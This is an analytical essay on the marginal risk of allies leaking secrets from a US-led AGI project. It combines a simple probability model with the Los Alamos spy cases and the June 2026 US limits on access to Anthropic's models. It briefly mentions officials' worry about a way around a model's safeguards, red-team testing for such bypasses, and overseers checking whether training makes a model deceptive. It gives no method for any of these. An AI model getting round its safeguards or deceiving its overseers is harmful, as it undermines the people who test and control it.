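Neither Aschenbrenner nor Andreessen concluded from weak security that the United States could admit allies at little risk. Aschenbrenner wanted companies and the government to fix the security. He cited an unnamed expert's estimate that China could probably steal a company's AGI weights if they were its top priority, even after a crash security program. Getting the chance below 10% would take something close to a government project, and a US-led AGI project might be one. If it protected insights as well as Aschenbrenner hopes it would protect weights, the baseline risk of theft would be low, and weak security would no longer be a reason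 to think that allies add little risk.

### A simple model of marginal risk

Let b be the baseline leak probability and q the chance that an ally would leak the same insight, independently of everyone else. The insight stays secret only if neither leak happens, which has probability (1 − b)(1 − q). The ally therefore increases the chance of a leak by:

1 − (1 − b)(1 − q) − b = q(1 − b)

Five equally risky allies increase the risk by (1 − b)(1 − (1 − q)⁵). The table applies these formulas to a project with 20 insights, where each ally has a 5% chance of leaking any one of them. These probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

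| Baseline chance of a leak | Expected leaks without allies | Added by one ally | Added by five allies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 18 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.95 | 4.3 |

If each of the 20 insights has a 30% baseline chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 99.9% (1 − 0.7²⁰). But on average 14 of the 20 would stay secret, and an ally could still leak those. Evidence that companies leak, even often, therefore doesn't establish that allies add no risk unless it shows that nearly everything leaks.

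An ally also adds more leaks to a secure project than to a leaky one. At a 90% baseline leak rate, the ally mostly leaks things the rival already has, but at 5%, a single ally nearly doubles the expected number of leaks, from 1 to 1.95. A classified AGI project would presumably have much tighter security than today's companies, so its supporters can't dismiss the risk from allies by pointing to the companies' weak security.

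A well-guarded project with allies can leak less than a badly guarded one without them. Suppose private companies have a 60% baseline, so they would lose 12 of the 20 insights. If a national project cut the baseline to 20%, it would lose four. Adding five allies would raise its losses to 7.6. Belfield ranks the security of these arrangements in the same order.

Counting leaks makes the argument from weak security look stronger than it is. Each additional ally reduces the number of insights that stay secret by an average of 5%, whatever the baseline. At a 90% baseline, the project has only two secrets left, and these are its entire lead over the rival in methods. Losing an average of 0.1 of those two secrets is the same 5% loss as losing 0.95 of 19.

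An ally could make up for the added risk by helping the project discover more. To end up with as many secrets as it would have without allies, a project would need about 5% more insights with one ally (1/0.95) and 29% more with five (1/0.95⁵). Twenty good researchers joining a project of 200 might produce the extra 5%, but 29% looks hard unless the allies also bring chips, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

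### Shared causes, timing and new recipients

In the model, an ally's leaks are independent of everyone else's. The ally in the table leaks an average of one insight out of 20, and at a 30% baseline there is a 30% chance that this insight would have leaked anyway, so the ally adds 0.7 leaks. But a spy agency that has heard about a valuable method may pursue it in London and San Francisco at once. If that raises the chance that the insight would have leaked anyway to 80%, the ally adds only 0.2 leaks.

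Leaks from the same ally can also depend on one another, because one spy with wide access can take everything. Suppose that an ally has a 5% chance of sending such a spy and otherwise leaks nothing. At a 30% baseline, the ally still adds 0.7 leaks on average, but the project has a 95% chance of losing nothing extra and a 5% chance of losing all 14 of the insights it would otherwise have kept. A government could reasonably fear a small chance of losing everything more than an occasional small leak. Compartmentalization would reduce the worst-case loss but might not reduce the average.

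The formula also ignores when a leak happens. If an ally leaks a method in February that would have leaked from an American company in October, the formula counts no additional leak, but the rival has gained eight months. Suppose each insight is worth protecting for one year, the probabilities in the table apply to that year, and the risk is constant throughout. One ally then shortens the average time an insight stays secret by about two days if the baseline risk of a leak is 90%, seven days if it is 30%, and nine days if it is 5%. By this measure, an ally does about four times as much damage to a well-guarded project with a 5% baseline as to one with a 90% baseline, compared with more than nine times as much by the count of leaks.

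The risk an ally adds also differs by rival. If China already had a 90% chance of getting an insight and Russia had a 5% chance, an ally certain to leak it to both would raise China's chance by 10 percentage points and Russia's by 95. An ally may even open a route to a country that nobody was guarding against, as happened when A. Q. Khan took Urenco's centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. The ally's own companies would also learn from the project, and the ally could use the methods in a competing one if the partnership broke up.

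### How many people learn the methods

The model treats an ally as one unit, but the risk comes from the people the ally sends. Suppose again that each person has a 1% chance each year of passing an insight to a rival. The last column of this table uses the 30% baseline and 20 insights.

| People from the ally who know each insight | Chance that the ally leaks it | Added leaks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 0.14 |
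| 5 | 5% | 0.7 |
| 50 | 39% | 5.5 |

Admitting five governments that send one person each therefore adds no more risk than admitting one government that sends five. A project could also divide 50 researchers from a single ally among eight compartments, so that only about six knew each insight. This would cut the chance that any given insight leaks from 39% to about 6%.

These figures assume that allied researchers are added to the American staff. If 20 Britons instead filled jobs that would have gone to 20 Americans, the added risk would be only the difference in risk between the two groups. That difference could be large if American agencies can't vet the Britons properly, or it could be close to zero. AI companies already employ many foreign nationals, so the staff would not be all American even without the allied researchers.

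Allied officials may not need to know the methods at all. Those who help decide whether to start a training run need to know its size, its timing and the results of safety tests, while the staff who set the learning schedule or filter the data have to know the methods. A government that sent only overseers would add very little risk of the algorithmic secrets leaking, unless the project briefed them in technical detail, as a company briefs its executives.

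Some overseers may want to judge whether a training method is making the model deceptive, and they would need a description of the method to do so. The project could show the description to a few allied specialists on site, which carries much less risk than giving it to whole research teams.

### The spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project is a historical test of the risk of admitting an ally. Oasis Albuquerque's *The British Mission to Los Alamos*, a notice for a lecture by the laboratory's senior historian, reports that two dozen scientists came to Los Alamos by way of Britain. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a spy.

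Fuchs had begun spying in Britain for the Soviet Union, according to *Spies*, an archived history page. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. He gave his courier, Harry Gold, sketches of Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. John Earl Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, calls Fuchs "a very high-placed and very useful source" in the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*.

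Theodore Hall was an American who had graduated from Harvard at 18. In October 1944, while visiting New York, he gave a Soviet contact a report on the scientists at Los Alamos and the basic science of implosion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* says that Hall sent vital secrets before Fuchs did. This can be true only of secrets from Los Alamos, because Fuchs was already a spy when he arrived there.

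David Greenglass, an American machinist in the Army, knew much less physics. He passed on a sample of part of the bomb's trigger and drawings of molds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that made the implosion even. In 2019 historians confirmed a fourth spy at the laboratory, an American named Oscar Seborer. Some have called him the most damaging of the four, but *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) concludes that the laboratory's documents suggest otherwise.

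Three of the four known spies at Los Alamos were Americans. The Manhattan Project also leaked outside Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* recounts that the FBI and Army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist, as a Soviet spy years before the public heard of Fuchs.

Britain looks worse per person. One spy among its two dozen scientists is about 4%, while three among several thousand other staff is about 0.1% or less. But most of those thousands had no access to the bomb's design, and the British figure would have been zero without Fuchs, so 4% is not a reliable rate. His case does support one part of the argument for exclusion, because American officials had accepted Britain's assurances about the people it sent, and Fuchs was a German refugee who had been active in the Communist Party.

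### What excluding Britain would have changed

Without the British mission, Fuchs would probably have stayed in Britain, where he could have betrayed British research but not the work at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union would still have learned the basic idea of implosion from Hall, so including the British added little to the risk of that idea leaking. It added much more to the risk for the detailed design, because Hall and Greenglass could not have supplied the design as well as Fuchs did. However, the Soviet Union had too little uranium in 1945 to use the design immediately.

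The model assigns no value to a second leak of the same secret, even though it can confirm the first. Soviet leaders feared that the Americans were feeding them disinformation, and a second account of the implosion design gave them confidence in the first. Confirmation would probably matter less for an algorithmic insight, because the recipient can test many stolen methods on a small model overnight.

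Excluding Britain would also have meant losing its scientists' help. Otto Frisch, who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, led the team that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction. James Tuck suggested using explosive lenses for the implosion bomb. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, called the mission's collaboration "absolutely essential" to the division's work, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He thought the final weapon would probably have been less efficient without it. General Groves considered the British contribution helpful but not vital, which suggests that excluding Britain might have delayed the project only a little. If Bethe was right, though, keeping Fuchs out this way would have meant a worse or later bomb.

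Britain also already knew that a bomb was feasible. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had written a six-page memorandum on the subject there in March 1940. According to Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, the memorandum allowed British scientists to discuss the matter with Americans as equals. The United States could withhold later discoveries from Britain, but Britain already had the idea that started the project.

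The United States tried to keep Britain at a distance. The two countries exchanged information until the middle of 1942. By the time Britain proposed closer cooperation that August, the US Army had taken over the American project, and the Americans probably no longer thought Britain had much to offer, according to *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983). Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation with the Quebec Agreement in August 1943.

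Even then, the Americans kept the British almost entirely out of Hanford, where they made the plutonium. James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, visited only once. But British scientists still learned a good deal about plutonium at Los Alamos, because they needed it for their work. Similarly, if an AGI project admitted allies to one team but not another, the allies would still learn about the second team's work wherever the two teams depended on each other.

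### The cut-off of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act ended most American nuclear cooperation with Britain in August 1946. Congress was writing the act when another spy scandal broke. In March, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Canadian side of the project and given the Soviet Union tiny samples of uranium.

The cut-off came too late to protect the wartime design, because Fuchs had already handed over his sketches, but it did limit how much he could learn about later American work. After he returned to Britain, he joined the nuclear research center at Harwell and kept spying. American codebreakers eventually identified him from Soviet cables, and he confessed to a British interrogator in January 1950. Excluding the British did nothing to stop Hall, who moved to the University of Chicago after the war and passed on information about the hydrogen bomb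 then in development.

Britain responded by building its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The United States then had an ally with its own nuclear secrets and laboratories and no obligation to follow American security rules. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958. The cut-off reduced the risk that British staff would leak new American work, but it also gave Soviet spies a separate British weapons program to penetrate.

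### American limits on allies in June 2026

The US government made a similar choice about access to finished AI models, and at first it made no exception for allies. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 has strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations. Fable 5 was the general-use version, with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

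Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access to two new frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied to citizens of allied countries too. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these legal grounds unprecedented. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

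The government reportedly imposed export limits on Anthropic because officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. These concerns had little to do with allies.

Allies lost access anyway. The European Union had been offered Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain asked the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

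On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organizations without a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had considered the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands and found the safeguards appropriate. Every organization on the list was American, but the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A French engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5 even though the French government could not. Officials had switched from judging people by nationality to judging their employers, which is closer to how an allied project would have to operate.

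That arrangement lasted four days, until the government lifted the remaining limits on June 30. It can impose them again, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concludes that allies will have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases.

We can infer little from these limits about how likely an ally is to leak an algorithmic insight. They covered the use of models, and a person can use Mythos 5 for months without learning how Anthropic trained it. But they matter to an ally deciding whether to put money or chips into an American project, because the United States might cut off its access overnight. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that such episodes will strengthen the push for national AI models. It reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems plans to design a "fully sovereign" British model. As after 1946, an ally that the United States shuts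 out has a reason to build its own, and its researchers may bring what they learned at American companies.

The restrictions can also deprive the United States of help with security. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was among the groups that spent thousands of hours looking for ways around Fable 5's safeguards before its release. In September the institute was not able to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch, although similar American organizations were, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. That was reportedly Anthropic's decision rather than the government's. Such testers need access to the model and may need information about its safeguards, but Anthropic could provide both without revealing its training recipe.
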